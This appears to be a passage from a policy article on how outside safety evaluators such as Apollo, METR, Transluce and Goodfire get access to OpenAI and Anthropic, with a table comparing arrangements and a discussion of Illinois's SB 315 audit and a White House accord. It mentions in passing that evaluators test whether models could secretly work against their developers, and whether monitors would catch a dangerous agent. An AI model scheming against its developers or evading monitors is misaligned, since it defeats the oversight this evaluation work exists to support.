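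The leader might not be able to talk to Apollo. According to TechCrunch reporting carried in UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. Anyone else who wants to talk to Apollo has to accept OpenAI's involvement. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

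The company has good reasons for some of these limits. Evaluators in its offices may overhear things unrelated to their work, and they could later join a rival. Even a careful evaluator can have security problems. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, though the key only gave access to public models. These risks justify vetting evaluators and controlling their devices more than they justify the company choosing whom evaluators may interview.

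The bigger gap is that none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, a point thezvi makes. This is what an outsider most needs to know after a safety leader leaves. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Apollo will check whether models could secretly work against their developers, and Transluce will spend six weeks on the company's alignment tests. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The three researchers OpenAI had dismissed that autumn called the programme a retreat from Sam Altman's September promise of employee-like access.

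| Arrangement | Who pays | Who can end access | Who may publish | Contact with departing staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR, from October 2026 | METR takes no payment | Probably Anthropic, since no law requires the arrangement | METR, subject to narrow redactions it can criticise | Anthropic encourages contact with current staff, but the position after they leave is unclear |
| OpenAI with METR and Redwood, July to August 2026 | METR took no payment; Redwood's terms are unclear | It ended after three weeks | The evaluators, but only a summary, with redactions they could not disclose | Some technical staff; no known right to interview leavers |
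| OpenAI and Apollo, agreed in November 2026 | Unclear | It ends after four months; terms for ending it early are unclear | Apollo, with redactions whose effect it can explain | Approved staff only, unless OpenAI is involved |

These arrangements could also create a new dependence on METR, which has worked inside both companies and reviews the risk reports of one of them. If METR lost funding, fell out with a company or made a serious mistake, there might be nobody with comparable knowledge to take over.

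### What Illinois and the White House accord can compel

Starting in 2028, Illinois's frontier safety law, SB 315, will require large developers to hire a third party every year for "an independent audit of compliance" with the law's main requirements. A developer cannot cancel the audit because the last one went badly, which makes it firmer than any of the voluntary arrangements. But the developer still hires the auditor and presumably pays for the audit.

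The audit is also about compliance with the law, so an auditor could report that a company had published the required framework without judging whether the company's monitors would catch a dangerous agent. The audit could still be useful after a departure. If the framework assigned a duty to a safety leader and nobody had performed it for six months, an auditor who checked the records should notice. However, the auditor probably could not make a former safety leader answer questions.

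The White House accord of 29 September 2026, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed with President Trump, calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It covers more companies than have so far admitted evaluators. It is voluntary, so the government cannot use it to force a company to admit an evaluator, publish a report or replace a safety leader. OpenAI nevertheless cited it when announcing its four evaluators, according to ITPro. A signatory still without an external auditor a year later would break no law, but its directors would have to explain why OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted evaluators and it had not.
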